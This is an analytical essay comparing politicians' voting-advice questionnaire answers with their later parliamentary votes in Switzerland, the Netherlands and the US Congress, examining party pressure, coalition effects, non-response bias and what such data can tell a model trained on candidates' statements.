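Conflict with the party line has by far the largest coefficient in both studies. It multiplies the odds of a change of position by 40, though Schwarz and colleagues describe this as making a change 40 times more likely. When a member's answer conflicted with the party line, the member voted with the party in roughly two-thirds of cases, which is odds of 2 to 1 in favour of switching. Dividing by 40 gives odds of 1 to 20 for members whose answer agreed with the party, or a probability of about 5%. Conflict therefore raises the probability of a switch from around 5% to around 67%, which is 14 times as high.

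In the later study, Fivaz and colleagues make a mistake on the same point. They write that conflict makes the odds of a change "about 500 times higher", but their coefficient of −3.98 corresponds to a factor of about 54.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of how many mismatches involved a conflict with the party line. If members switched on 67% of the answers that conflicted with the party line, 5% of other answers and 15% of all answers, then about one answer in six conflicted with it, and those answers would account for about seven in ten mismatches. On the same figures, members voted with the party line about 90% of the time and with their own answers about 85% of the time. The party line was therefore a slightly better guide to members' votes than what they had told voters, though nobody could know the party line in advance.

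Both studies probably exaggerate the party's influence because they define the party line as the position that most of the party's members took in the vote itself. Their measure of conflict therefore overlaps with the outcome that the regression is supposed to explain. If all ten members of a party answer "yes" to a new tax, but a recession begins and each separately decides to vote against it, the party line is "against". All ten answers then count as conflicting with the party line, and all ten members appear to have given way to their party. The regression would show a very large party effect even though nobody pressured them.

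The questionnaire would be a better source for the party line, because thousands of candidates' answers show where each party stood before the election. Researchers could then tell whether members with unusual views had voted with their colleagues or whole parties had changed position. A model trained on a party's pooled comments would mostly average out unusual views, so in the first case it might predict the party's votes better than the 85% figure suggests. If the whole party had changed position, the model would be wrong about nearly every member.

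Some evidence does suggest that the party has a real influence. Fivaz and colleagues found that the time between the questionnaire and the vote had no clear effect on how often votes differed from answers. If new events were the main reason for changes of mind, mismatches should become more common over time. But this evidence is indirect, and a single event can change opinions within weeks.

Schwarz and colleagues offer three explanations for why members move towards their party: others in the party may persuade or press them, they may go along with the party because they don't care much about the issue, or they may have answered the questionnaire tactically. The researchers doubt that coercion explains the results for the centre parties, which traditionally give members more leeway than the Social Democrats or the People's Party. The centre parties had the most mismatches, whereas one would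 expect them to have fewer if discipline were the main cause.

### Weak answers

Fivaz and colleagues added preference strength to the analysis, which gives a partial test of the second explanation. Their counts for the four possible answers show a large difference between full and weak ones:

| Answer | Votes compared | Mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,864 | 163 | 9% |
| Rather yes | 620 | 226 | 36% |
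| Rather no | 483 | 146 | 30% |
| No | 1,771 | 116 | 7% |

A full "yes" or "no" matched the candidate's later vote 92% of the time, but a "rather yes" or "rather no" matched it only 66% of the time. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, so these weaker answers are much less useful for predicting votes. They made up 23% of all answers but 57% of the mismatches.

In these raw counts, the odds of a match are about six times higher for a full answer than for a weak one. In the regression the factor falls to 3.5, probably because weak answers also conflict with the party line more often, and the regression assigns part of the difference to that conflict. Preference strength is still the second-strongest factor in the study. It is also useful in practice because anyone can see it before the election, whereas the party line is unknown until the vote.

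In these counts, members also abandoned support more often than opposition, among both weak and full answers. This is probably because someone can favour a policy in principle but reject a particular bill. For example, a supporter of a minimum wage might vote against a bill because the amount is too high or the exceptions are too wide, while someone who opposes any minimum wage can vote against almost every version. If so, some of these mismatches come from differences between the question and the bill, even though the researchers accepted only questions and bills that matched well.

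Candidates could also choose "rather" for tactical reasons, since simulations by Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues show that softened answers can bring a party more recommendations. Such candidates would still hold firm views and vote accordingly, so their softened answers should match their votes about as often as full answers do. In the data from 2003 and 2007, softened answers matched votes much less often, so most of them seem to have expressed real doubt or a willingness to compromise. Candidates may have become more tactical since then, now that more voters use the site.

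### Party guidance and strategic answers

The third explanation, that candidates answer tactically, has some direct evidence. Some Swiss parties are known to send their candidates guidelines for filling in the questionnaire. Ladner, Schwarz and Fivaz (2008) examined this practice in *Die Positionierung der Nationalratskandidierenden 2007*, a study of the 2,635 candidates who completed the questionnaire for the 2007 election. Of the 1,660 candidates who replied to a survey after the election, just over a third had received advice from their party on how to answer.

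According to Fivaz and colleagues, only 10% of candidates followed their party's guidelines to a considerable extent, and another 45% followed them partly, on a few specific questions. These percentages probably describe only the candidates who received guidelines, because 55% of all candidates can't have followed guidelines that only about a third received. If so, roughly 4% of all candidates followed them closely and 16% followed them partly. Candidates said that their own political position was by far the most important influence on their answers.

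People may not admit to copying their party's answers, so Ladner and colleagues also compared the answers of candidates who reported receiving guidance with those of party colleagues who did not. They measured the average gap per question on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column below adds each party's congruence with abstentions left out:

| Party | Candidates who received guidance | Average gap in answers | Congruence |
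|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 56.4% | 5.2 | 93.4% |
| Liberals | 42.4% | 8.7 | 80.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 38.3% | 7.8 | 75.8% |
| People's Party | 20.9% | 5.5 | 86.6% |
| Greens | 17.1% | 3.5 | 93.7% |

The gaps are small, and the guidance caused at most part of them. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so even two randomly chosen halves of a party would show a gap above zero. Cantonal sections also differ in their politics, so if only some sent out guidelines, their candidates' answers would have differed from other candidates' answers even without the guidelines.

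Parties that advised more of their candidates did not consistently have lower congruence. The Social Democrats advised the largest share and the Greens the smallest, yet their congruence rates were equally high and among the highest of the five parties. Five parties are too few to establish a pattern, and there is little reason to expect a simple one because, as Ladner and colleagues pointed out, candidates who follow the party's advice during a campaign will probably also follow its line in parliament. Their answers and votes will then agree because both come from the party.

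Congruence therefore does not measure sincerity. A candidate who copies the party's answers and later votes with the party scores 100% without revealing a personal opinion, while one who answers honestly but then gives way to colleagues who disagree scores lower. The copied answers are good data for predicting how a party will vote, but they make the party look more united than it is, so they are poor data for modelling the range of opinion among its candidates.

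### How far the 85% applies

The 34 matched items are about a quarter of the 143 questions in the two questionnaires, and Fivaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how well the answers predict a member's voting as a whole. Many questions never lead to a vote because the political agenda changes or because the question is too broad to correspond to a single bill. Parties may already have settled their positions on the questions that do reach parliament, in which case congruence on the rest would be lower. It could also be higher, since proposals that reach a vote have usually been through the kind of compromise that leads members to vote differently from their answers. The two studies don't provide a way to tell which.

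The Swiss figure measures whether members voted as they said they would, so a member on the losing side of every vote can still have perfect congruence. Most earlier research on election promises counted how many became government policy, and found rates from about 50% for Irish coalition governments to about 80% for single-party governments in Britain. Voting as promised is easier than turning a promise into policy, because members control their own votes but not the result.

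Only people who won seats could vote in parliament, whereas most of the comments used for training came from people who lost. Ladner and colleagues compared the answers of the 187 participants who were elected in 2007 with those of all the candidates. The elected members stood somewhat further to the right. Almost 60% of candidates wanted a minimum wage, compared with 40% of those elected. New nuclear power stations had majority support among elected members but not among candidates as a whole. Part of the reason is that left-wing and centre-left parties put up more lists, many with little chance of winning a seat, which affects the overall average more than it affects any single party. The comparison does not show how far winners differed from losers within each party, which is what matters for a model that answers by party.

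Both studies cover votes only up to 2009, six years before candidates wrote the earliest comments used to train the Swiss model. Swiss parties have voted more cohesively since the 2000s. This could mean that members with unusual views give way to their party more often, which would lower congruence, or that parties now choose candidates who already agree with them, which would raise it.

More recent evidence is consistent with the older studies but less detailed. On its website, smartvote announces its own comparison of answers and votes for the 2019 to 2023 parliamentary term, which began with one of the elections in the training data. It describes the agreement as "significantly higher than often assumed" and mentions that there were deviations. The announcement doesn't give a percentage or explain how smartvote treated abstentions. The organisation also has an interest in the result, because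 it is financed mainly by fees from parties, candidates and media partners, and its service is of little use to voters if the answers are unreliable.

People's assumptions about politicians are a low standard for comparison. In a 2006 international survey, roughly 30% of Swiss respondents disagreed that elected members try to keep their promises, and another 33% neither agreed nor disagreed. Candidates' later votes could match their answers well below 85% of the time and still exceed these expectations.

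In *Landratswahlen Glarus* (2026), the newspaper Südostschweiz checked the smartvote answers of politicians in the small canton of Glarus and concluded that they generally do what they promise and often have good reasons when they don't. The University of Zurich is developing a computer-based method for measuring whether members of the national parliament keep the promises they make in political texts such as manifestos and speeches. This method would include promises on issues missing from the smartvote questionnaire, but politicians choose which promises to make in such texts and can word them vaguely, a difficulty that questionnaires avoid.

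## Dutch parties' answers compared with their votes

Swiss members of parliament sometimes abandoned an answer when their party took the other side. Members of Dutch parties almost always vote together, so the Dutch record shows little of this pressure within parties. It does show the pressure on a whole party when it joins a coalition government. In the 2014 study by Fivaz and colleagues, Dutch opposition parties voted in line with 81.6% of their questionnaire answers, while governing parties did so for only 51.0%, about the rate expected from random voting.

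### How the researchers matched answers with votes

The Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, has 150 members. No party has won a majority since the country introduced proportional representation in 1917, so parties govern in coalitions. After the 2006 election, the Christian Democrats (CDA), Labour (PvdA) and the small ChristenUnie formed one. Members usually vote by a show of hands, and the record lists parties instead of individuals, so the comparison is between a party's answer and its vote.

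The answers came from two voting advice sites. StemWijzer let parties agree, disagree or choose neither, while Kieskompas gave them five options from "fully agree" to "fully disagree". For 49 statements on these sites, the researchers found proposals on the same subject that later came to a vote. A coder rated each match from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those rated 50 or higher. A rating of 50 meant an adequate match on a somewhat different issue, so some Dutch matches are looser than the Swiss ones.

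Parliament often voted more than once on the same subject. In those cases the researchers used the party's most common vote, so a party that backed one motion and opposed two counted as against. This reduced 1,128 party votes, a count that already leaves out neutral answers, to 433 pairs:

| Parties | Pairs | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Three governing parties | 134 | 51.0% |
| Seven opposition parties | 299 | 81.6% |
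| All ten | 433 | 72.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of parties. Most parties contributed a similar number of pairs, whatever their size, but the three governing parties held more than half of the seats. Weighting parties by seats would make overall congruence roughly 65%.

### The effect of holding office

In the raw figures, the odds that a party's vote matched its answer were about four times as high for opposition parties as for governing parties. After controlling for other factors, including party size and distance from the political centre, Fivaz and colleagues estimated that the odds were six to seven times as high. Neither size nor distance from the centre had an effect once they controlled for whether a party was in government.

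Tactical answering is unlikely to explain the gap. Dutch parties have admitted to answering these questionnaires tactically, but to produce a gap this large, the three that later took office would have had to do so far more than the other seven. All of them wanted votes, and none knew for certain who would govern, so they had similar reasons to answer tactically.

A harder problem is that the study covers only one coalition. Its three members may have differed from the other parties in ways that the regression could not capture. They also usually voted together, so their 134 pairs provide less evidence than 134 independent pairs would. Comparing the same parties in and out of office would be a stronger test. Still, the result agrees with earlier research on the Dutch parliament, which found that the division between government and opposition strongly affects how parties vote.

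### The nuclear energy votes

Before the election, the CDA said it favoured expanding nuclear energy. In office, it voted against motions from the right-wing opposition for more nuclear power and motions from the left-wing opposition for a moratorium on new nuclear plants. Fivaz and colleagues conclude that the party seemed to prefer leaving the matter to the government.

A researcher who counted only the first set of votes would find that the CDA looked like an opponent of nuclear power, while the second set alone would make it look like a supporter. Its congruence on the issue would depend on which motions the researcher happened to match with the statement. If the researcher included both kinds, the party's most common vote would depend on how many of each the opposition had proposed.

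A simple model shows why such votes reveal so little. Let *v* be the value a party places on a policy, positive if it favours the policy and negative if it opposes it. Let *c* be the cost of siding with the opposition, such as a quarrel with coalition partners or the loss of control over timing and details. The party votes for an opposition motion only if

v > c.

For an opposition party, *c* is close to zero, so its vote shows whether *v* is positive or negative. For a governing party, *c* can be large. The party then votes against the motion if it dislikes the policy, or if it likes the policy but wants even more to avoid the quarrel.

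Invented numbers show how much information is lost. Suppose an observer thinks a party is equally likely to favour or oppose a policy, and the party always rejects motions for policies it opposes. If a governing party also rejects 90% of the opposition motions it agrees with, the probability that it favours the policy after a vote against is

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

The observer started at 50%, so they have learned almost nothing from the vote. If an opposition party rejects only 10% of the motions it agrees with, the same calculation gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. A governing party's vote *for* an opposition motion would be strong evidence of support, but such votes are rarer.

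Fivaz and colleagues think this habit of rejecting opposition proposals is the main reason for the governing parties' low score. The other likely reason is bargaining. A party may give up a policy in coalition talks in exchange for something else, then vote against that policy. The vote then reflects a real change in what the party will do, even though its opinion of the policy may be unchanged. The published figures do not separate the two causes. Comparing governing parties' votes on the cabinet's own bills with their votes on opposition motions would help, but most of the Dutch votes were on motions.

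The opposition's 81.6% should also be read with care, because Dutch parties' votes matched their answers best where the votes had the fewest consequences. Most opposition motions fail, so an opposition party can usually vote for what it promised without having to fund the policy or make it work. Such a vote is in some ways a second public statement, since these motions, as Fivaz and colleagues note, let parties show voters that they have acted on their pledges.

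### Which answers were more reliable

Governing parties' habit of rejecting motions may also explain a pattern in the counts for each type of answer:

| Answer | Pairs | Mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieskompas: fully agree | 49 | 8 | 16% |
| Kieskompas: agree | 73 | 33 | 45% |
| Kieskompas: disagree | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| Kieskompas: fully disagree | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| StemWijzer: agree | 101 | 34 | 34% |
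| StemWijzer: disagree | 96 | 24 | 25% |

(These counts give an overall congruence of 73%, one point higher than the published figure.)

Across both sites, parties voted in line with 80% of their "disagree" answers but only 66% of their "agree" answers. Swiss members also abandoned support more often than opposition. In the Netherlands, a governing party that rejects nearly every opposition motion will automatically vote in line with many of its "disagree" answers and against many of its "agree" answers.

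Strong Kieskompas answers also appeared more reliable, with 87% of full answers matching the vote, compared with 69% of weak ones. However, Fivaz and colleagues found no clear effect of preference strength in their regression. They estimated that a strong answer multiplied the odds of a match by about 1.8, but they had only 196 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.8. That range includes both no effect and the factor of 3.5 found in Switzerland. The Dutch data are too few to settle whether strong answers are better predictors for parties, as they are for individual members.

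Issue importance had a clearer effect. Experts had rated each policy area's importance to each party from 0 to 10, and each additional point multiplied the odds of a match by about 1.3, so a three-point difference roughly doubled them. This may be because parties in coalition talks give way on the issues they care about least. But the ratings date from 2010, so the experts may have judged an issue important partly because they had seen the party stand firm on it. A 2001 study of Dutch governments found no such effect on whether manifesto promises became policy.

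Congruence was also more likely when the statement and the motion matched more closely. Fivaz and colleagues call this effect small, which is true for a single point on their 100-point scale, but moving from an "adequate" match, rated 60, to a "very good" one, rated 90, multiplies the odds of congruence by about 2.5. That is enough to raise a 65% probability to 82%. Some of the Dutch incongruence therefore probably reflects differences between the statement and the motion. Because the Swiss researchers accepted only good matches, politics may not explain the whole gap between the Dutch figure of 72% and the Swiss figure of 86%.

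### Promises in manifestos

Studies of election manifestos find that governing parties keep more promises than opposition parties do. This need not contradict the Dutch result, because these studies count promises that became policy, not how parties voted. An opposition party gets no credit for voting for a proposal that fails, and a governing party can vote against an opposition motion but get credit for later carrying out much the same policy itself.

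In the largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) checked 18,743 promises from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. (Thomson and colleagues' 2017 version covers more than 20,000 promises from 57 campaigns.) They counted a statement as a promise only if someone could later establish whether the party had done what it said, so "We support fair treatment for all" would not qualify. When seven researchers independently judged a sample of 40 promises as fully, partly or not fulfilled, pairs of researchers agreed 93% of the time on average.

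Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their promises, but the rate varied with the type of government:

| Governing parties | Promises at least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Britain, single-party majority governments | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 68% |
| All 12 countries | 59% |

The British rate is slightly above the roughly 80% found in earlier studies. Ireland, at about 50% in those studies, was again among the lowest, along with Bulgaria, Austria and Italy. With other factors held constant, the odds that a promise was fulfilled were about a third as high under a majority coalition as under a single-party majority government. Surprisingly, single-party governments did no worse with a minority than with a majority, so finding votes in parliament seems to be less of an obstacle than sharing the cabinet.

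In the Dutch coalition that took office in 1994, for example, Labour had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, while the Liberals (VVD) had promised to freeze them. The government partly fulfilled Labour's promise and did not fulfil the Liberals'.

Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely than its partners to have its promises fulfilled. The odds of a promise being fulfilled roughly doubled if another governing party had made a similar one. Controlling the relevant ministry made no reliable difference, which suggests that coalition partners bargain over policy together instead of leaving each minister free to act.

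Parties drop many of their promises before the government starts work. Praprotnik's *The Fulfilment of Election Pledges in Austria* found that the three parties that formed a government after the 2024 election included only 45% of their promises, in full or in part, in their coalition agreement. The average for the Austrian coalitions studied so far is 51%.

Governing parties in the 12 countries fulfilled 89% of their promises to keep things as they are, compared with 56% of their promises of change. The Dutch and Swiss questionnaires show a similar difference between opposing a proposal and supporting one. A party that opposes a new policy often only has to leave the law alone, while one that supports it may need money, a suitable bill and its partners' consent.

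### Other parliaments

A 2010 study by Skop compared answers with votes in the Czech Republic. Fivaz and colleagues describe the Czech rate of agreement as "significantly lower" than the Swiss and Dutch rates, but don't give the number. Skop suggested that parties in eastern Europe keep fewer promises because their democracies are young.

*Election Pledges in the Czech Republic (2010–2013)* (2015) offers another explanation. It concludes that Czech parties do try to fulfil their manifesto promises, but that the structure of the party system prevents them from keeping a high share. The low rates in Ireland, Austria and Italy are also evidence that a democracy's age is not the main cause. However, Thomson and colleagues found that parties with no previous experience of government kept fewer promises than parties already in office. Young democracies have more of these inexperienced parties,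 so the two explanations could both be partly right.

In Germany, the Wahl-O-Mat compares voters' views with parties' stated positions. Another site, DeinWal, asks voters how they would have voted on questions that the Bundestag decided between 2021 and 2025 and shows which parties voted the same way, as heise online's *Bundestag election* explains. If German governing parties behaved like Dutch ones, the two sites' results should differ most for the parties that were in office.

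Germany's liberal Free Democrats left the governing coalition in November 2024, so researchers could compare how well the party's votes matched its answers in government and in opposition. However, the election followed in February 2025, leaving few opposition votes by the party to study.

Finland would be a good place to separate the effect of being in government from the effect of the party line, because voters there choose individual candidates, as in Switzerland, but broad coalitions govern, as in the Netherlands. If being in government is the main cause, Finnish members should vote against their answers more often when their party governs, even on issues where they agreed with their party before the election. Congruence in the European Parliament should then be closer to the Dutch opposition's 82% than to the governing parties' 51%, because its members do not divide into a governing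 coalition and an opposition as Dutch parties do.

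## American candidates' answers compared with their votes in Congress

American voters choose each member of Congress by name, and a president stays in office after losing a vote there. Members are therefore under less pressure than Dutch governing parties to vote against what they promised. Researchers have either matched single answers with single bills, as the Swiss and Dutch studies did, or condensed all of a candidate's answers into one left–right score and compared it with the candidate's voting record. The answers separate Democrats from Republicans almost perfectly, but they distinguish members of the same party much less reliably.

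### The questionnaire and who declined to answer it

Most of this research uses a questionnaire from Project Vote Smart, now called Vote Smart, a non-partisan organisation that collects information about candidates. The organisation has questioned candidates at every election since 1992, according to Vote Smart (2020). The questionnaire was called the National Political Awareness Test (NPAT) until 2008, when it became the Political Courage Test. It goes to candidates for president, Congress, governor and the state legislatures. According to Vote Smart's *About the Political Courage Test*, candidates pass if they answer, whatever they say, and fail if they refuse.

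*Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) describes three kinds of question put to candidates. Most list several policies, and candidates mark the ones they support. Questions on taxes and spending offer six options, from "greatly increase" to "eliminate". Candidates answer the rest with yes, no or "undecided".

A blank next to a policy on these lists may mean that the candidate opposes it, has no view or overlooked it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with smartvote, which makes candidates answer every question. Moskowitz and colleagues count a blank as not supporting the policy, which is reasonable for an overall score. But a researcher who read every blank as a promise to vote against the policy would wrongly count some votes for it as broken promises.

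Refusals are a bigger problem. In 1996, 72% of congressional candidates answered, but Vote Smart counted only 38% in 2010 and 23% in 2012. Lynch (2016) reported a rate of 24% for 2016 in *Vote Smart: Most Iowa congressional candidates 'lack courage'*. The rate was 26% in 2018 and 24% in 2020. Vote Smart contacted candidates up to 14 times. Those who refused usually said they feared opponents would use their answers in attack advertisements, and Vote Smart says that both major parties and campaign consultants advise candidates not to answer.

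Most Swiss candidates do answer, since smartvote recommends only those who have. An American candidate who doesn't answer seems to lose little.

Candidates who decline to answer the questionnaire tend to be better funded than those who answer. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Vote Smart observed that the campaigns able to raise the most money were generally the least willing to answer (Public News Service, 2007). Clinton, Giuliani and Obama were among those who had not answered. Earlier research cited by Moskowitz and colleagues found that in congressional races from 1996 to 2006, candidates who answered spent less than those who didn't, though they ran in similar districts. Well-funded candidates win more often, so the questionnaire probably misses a disproportionate number of future members of Congress.

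Vote Smart also infers politicians' positions from speeches, campaign materials and voting records, whether or not they answered its questionnaire. Anyone using its data to train a model should keep the inferred positions separate from the questionnaire answers, because a position inferred from a member's votes will automatically agree with those votes. Mixing the two would make stated and enacted positions look closer than they are.

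### Promises on the environment

Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises*, compared answers to the 1996 questionnaire with votes on environmental issues in the 105th Congress (1997–1998). Members voted in line with their answers 73% of the time. That rate is well below the Swiss figure of about 85% and close to the Dutch figure of 72%, though it covers only one policy area.

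The 73% figure covers only members who answered, and they may have been the most willing to keep their promises. Suppose half the members of a hypothetical Congress are committed and keep 80% of their promises, while the other half are cautious and keep 60%. The true average is 70%. If 90% of the committed members and 50% of the cautious ones answer the questionnaire, the response rate is 70% and the measured average is 73%. If only 40% of the committed members and 8% of the cautious ones answer, the response rate falls to 24% and the measured average rises to 77%. The fall in response rates since 1996 could therefore make politicians look more reliable even if their behavior hasn't changed.

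Ringquist and Dasse addressed this with a bivariate probit model with selection, which estimates two equations together. The first predicts whether a candidate answered the questionnaire, and the second predicts how those who answered later voted. Both equations leave out some influences, such as the caution in the example above. The model estimates whether the influences missing from one are related to those missing from the other, for instance whether members who were unexpectedly willing to answer were also unexpectedly likely to keep their word. If they were, it adjusts the second equation accordingly.

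The adjustment works best when the first equation includes something that affects whether candidates answer but not how they vote, such as how busy the campaign office was on the day the questionnaire arrived. Without such a factor, the adjustment relies largely on an assumption about how the unexplained parts are distributed, which is hard to check.

With this method, the answers helped to predict votes even after Ringquist and Dasse controlled for party, race, gender, campaign contributions and the member's previous environmental votes. So the questionnaire contained information about sitting members that voters could not have got from the members' party and voting record.

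*Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* (Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor, 2013), a follow-up to the earlier article, concludes that legislators "routinely defect" from their environmental promises. The earlier article had concluded that they routinely keep them, but both descriptions are consistent with legislators breaking about one promise in four.

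The follow-up's more important finding is that members were much more likely to abandon promises to protect the environment than promises to oppose such protection. This resembles the Swiss and Dutch results, where support for a proposal was also less reliable than opposition, and part of the explanation may be the same. Control of the agenda may matter too. Republicans held both chambers in the 105th Congress, so a Republican who had promised stronger protection often had to defy party leaders to keep that promise, while one who had promised less regulation could follow them. Ringquist and colleagues did find that the majority party influenced whether members broke their promises, as did partisanship, constituents and the likely effect on policy.

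A language model trained on these promises would make Congress look more supportive of environmental protection than its votes show. Training on more candidates' answers wouldn't correct this, because the errors are in one direction and don't average out.

Campaign statements can also understate a candidate's support for a policy. According to *When Climate Hits Home*, Democrats from districts with many jobs in carbon-intensive industries are less likely than other Democrats to advocate environmental policies when they campaign, but they vote for those policies just as consistently. A study of broken promises would miss this difference because these members vote for policies they never promised to support.

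### One number for a member's overall position

Researchers can match a candidate's answer with a bill only if Congress later voted on the issue, which is true of few answers. Even if every answer matched the later vote, the answers might predict votes no better than party membership does. If every Democrat promises to support a bill, every Republican promises to oppose it, and they all keep their promises, consistency is 100%, but anyone who knew the members' parties could have predicted every vote. A research project summarised on Grantome therefore treats consistency and predictive value as separate questions. It set out to compare candidates' positions with votes in Congress and twelve state legislatures.

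To use all the answers at once, political scientists estimate an ideal point, a single number that summarises where someone stands. The usual model places every bill on a left–right line. Current law is at point *a*, and the law would move to point *b* if the bill passed. A member whose ideal point is *x* prefers whichever is closer, apart from a random influence *ε*, and votes yes if

(x − a)² − (x − b)² + ε > 0.

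The first term is the squared distance to current law and the second is the squared distance to the bill. (Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, print the two distances the other way round, which contradicts their own description of the model.)

If current law is at 0 and the bill at 1, a member at 0.6 gets 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and a member at 0.2 gets 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.60. If *ε* follows a standard normal distribution, the first member has a 58% chance of voting yes and the second a 27% chance. A member at 0.5, halfway between current law and the bill, is equally likely to vote either way.

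Researchers observe only the votes, so they use a computer to find the positions of members and bills that make those votes most probable. The same procedure works on questionnaires if each answer is treated as a vote for or against a policy. The best-known scores based on votes are Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from −1 for the most liberal members of Congress to 1 for the most conservative.

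An ideal point describes a pattern of choices but doesn't explain it. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, notes that scores based on votes may reflect constituents' opinions, the wish for re-election and party pressure as well as a member's own beliefs. He supports reading them as beliefs by pointing out that they stay fairly stable through a career and that two senators from the same state often have quite different scores. So when a member's questionnaire score and voting score disagree, there is no simple rule for deciding which is closer to what the member thinks.

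### Differences between parties and within them

Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared six ways of measuring candidates' positions, one of which was the NPAT. The measures typically assigned candidates to the correct party more than 95% of the time. Within each party, the measures agreed much less. These are the correlations between NPAT scores and the other five, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

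| Compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in a state legislature | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Ratings by experts | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Ratings by survey respondents | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Campaign donors | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Twitter followers | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The state legislature figures give the questionnaire some support, because state votes are the only other measure based on what politicians did in office. But the scores for state legislators use NPAT answers to put legislators from different states on a common scale, so the two measures are not fully independent. The Twitter scores exist for only one Congress, and chance may explain part of the gap between the parties there.

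A high overall correlation can hide the lack of any relationship within the parties, as six invented members show:

| Member | Party | Questionnaire score | Voting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrat | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B | Democrat | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | Democrat | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| D | Republican | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | Republican | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F | Republican | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.94 across all six candidates, but exactly zero among the Democrats and among the Republicans. A's questionnaire answers are well to the left of C's, yet their voting scores are identical. The overall correlation is high only because every Democrat is far from every Republican on both measures.

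Tausanovitch and Warshaw therefore tested how much each measure improves on the party label. They took people who had never served in the House, measured their positions before the election and looked at their votes in the next Congress. For each vote, they fitted one statistical model that used only the member's score and another that used only the member's party, then counted the errors:

improvement = (party model's errors − score model's errors) / party model's errors

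For members with NPAT scores, party label correctly classified 93.4% of votes and the NPAT scores classified 93.9%. Per 1,000 votes, that is about 66 errors using party label and 61 using NPAT scores. The exact reduction in errors was 7.3%, based on only 39 cases, each of which is one member in one Congress.

No other measure did much better than the questionnaire. Votes in a state legislature reduced errors by 9.4%, expert ratings by 5.2%, campaign donors by 3.5% and survey respondents' ratings by 2%. Even DW-NOMINATE, which uses the votes themselves, reduced errors by only 15% for House members as a whole. Members of Congress vote with their party so often that any measure of individual differences has few errors left to correct. The questionnaire may achieve nearly half the error reduction of a single left–right score, but this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different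 groups of members.

The researchers fitted both models to each vote after it took place, so the 93.4%, like the party line in the Swiss studies, is not a forecast that anyone could have made on election day.

Moskowitz and colleagues found a closer relationship, with a correlation between questionnaire scores and voting scores of 0.91 overall, 0.79 among Democrats and 0.71 among Republicans. Squaring the correlations within each party shows that the questionnaire accounts for about 62% of the variation in voting scores among Democrats and 51% among Republicans. Tausanovitch and Warshaw found that no measure taken before a member entered the House explained more than about a third of the variation within either party.

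Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Moskowitz and colleagues did not restrict this comparison to newcomers. A sitting member who has already voted for a policy will probably mark support for it on the next questionnaire, so the answers can reflect earlier votes. The researchers also left out candidates who skipped a third or more of the core questions, and they used voting scores that summarise a whole career, which are less noisy than scores for a single term. The lower figures are more relevant to a model trained on candidates' answers, since most candidates have no record in Congress.

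Casual political statements reveal even less about differences within a party. *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators* (Wynes, Dickau and colleagues, 2022) examined 401,539 tweets that 518 members of Congress posted in the six months before the 2020 election. It classified 4,881 as supporting climate action or awareness and 138 as opposing it. Democrats wrote 92% of the supportive tweets, and Republicans wrote all of the opposing ones. With party and local opinion controlled for, members who posted supportive tweets more often were not significantly more likely to cast supportive votes. The votes came from 2019 and 2020, so many of them preceded the tweets, and the study measured how often members raised the subject more than what they promised. Still, researchers who supplement questionnaires with social media posts can expect to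 learn mainly the author's party.

### Holding the questions constant

Votes are also an imperfect record of politicians' positions, because Congress chooses what to vote on and its choices change. Moskowitz and colleagues found that budgets and economic regulation took up 35% of House votes in 2005–06 and 62% in 2011–12. Party leaders can also schedule a vote precisely because it divides the parties.

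Suppose a member takes the conservative side on 90% of social issues and 60% of economic ones. If social issues make up a tenth of the votes, the member votes conservatively 63% of the time. If their share rises to three-tenths, the figure rises to 69%, and the member appears to have moved to the right even though their opinions haven't changed.

Repeating the same questions avoids this problem. Moskowitz and colleagues took the NPAT questions that appeared in all seven elections from 1996 to 2008 and compared each House candidate's answers over time. Between one election and the next, the average candidate's score moved by 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, indistinguishable from no change. But over the same period, the average voting score of the 27 Republicans who served throughout and had answered the questionnaire rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the issues before Congress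 may have changed more than the members did.

They attribute the growing distance between the parties to new members, mainly Republicans who were more conservative than those they replaced. Most of the change was on cultural issues such as abortion, and little was on economic ones. The gap between the parties on cultural questions was 24 percentage points among members who left Congress and 41 among those who joined.

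The data suggest that individual candidates kept the same positions, but they don't exclude a slow drift. Republican candidates' scores moved right by 0.008 per election, and the margin of error allows for as much as 0.026. Over the six intervals between 1996 and 2008, the higher figure would add up to about 0.16, though the questionnaire and voting scales are not directly comparable. Tausanovitch and Warshaw found nearly the opposite pattern in NPAT scores, with Democrats accounting for almost all of the growing distance between the parties. They took this as a sign that the questionnaire is a biased guide to voting. The two studies used different sets of candidates, and neither explains the disagreement.

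The answers do respond to events, as one would expect of real opinions. In the elections from 1996 to 2000, 21% of candidates wanted to spend more on defence intelligence, and after the attacks of September 2001 more than 70% did. Of the 139 candidates who answered in both 2000 and 2002, 69 switched to supporting an increase and three switched the other way. Support for withdrawing American troops from Iraq rose from 31% of candidates in 2004 to 59% in 2006.

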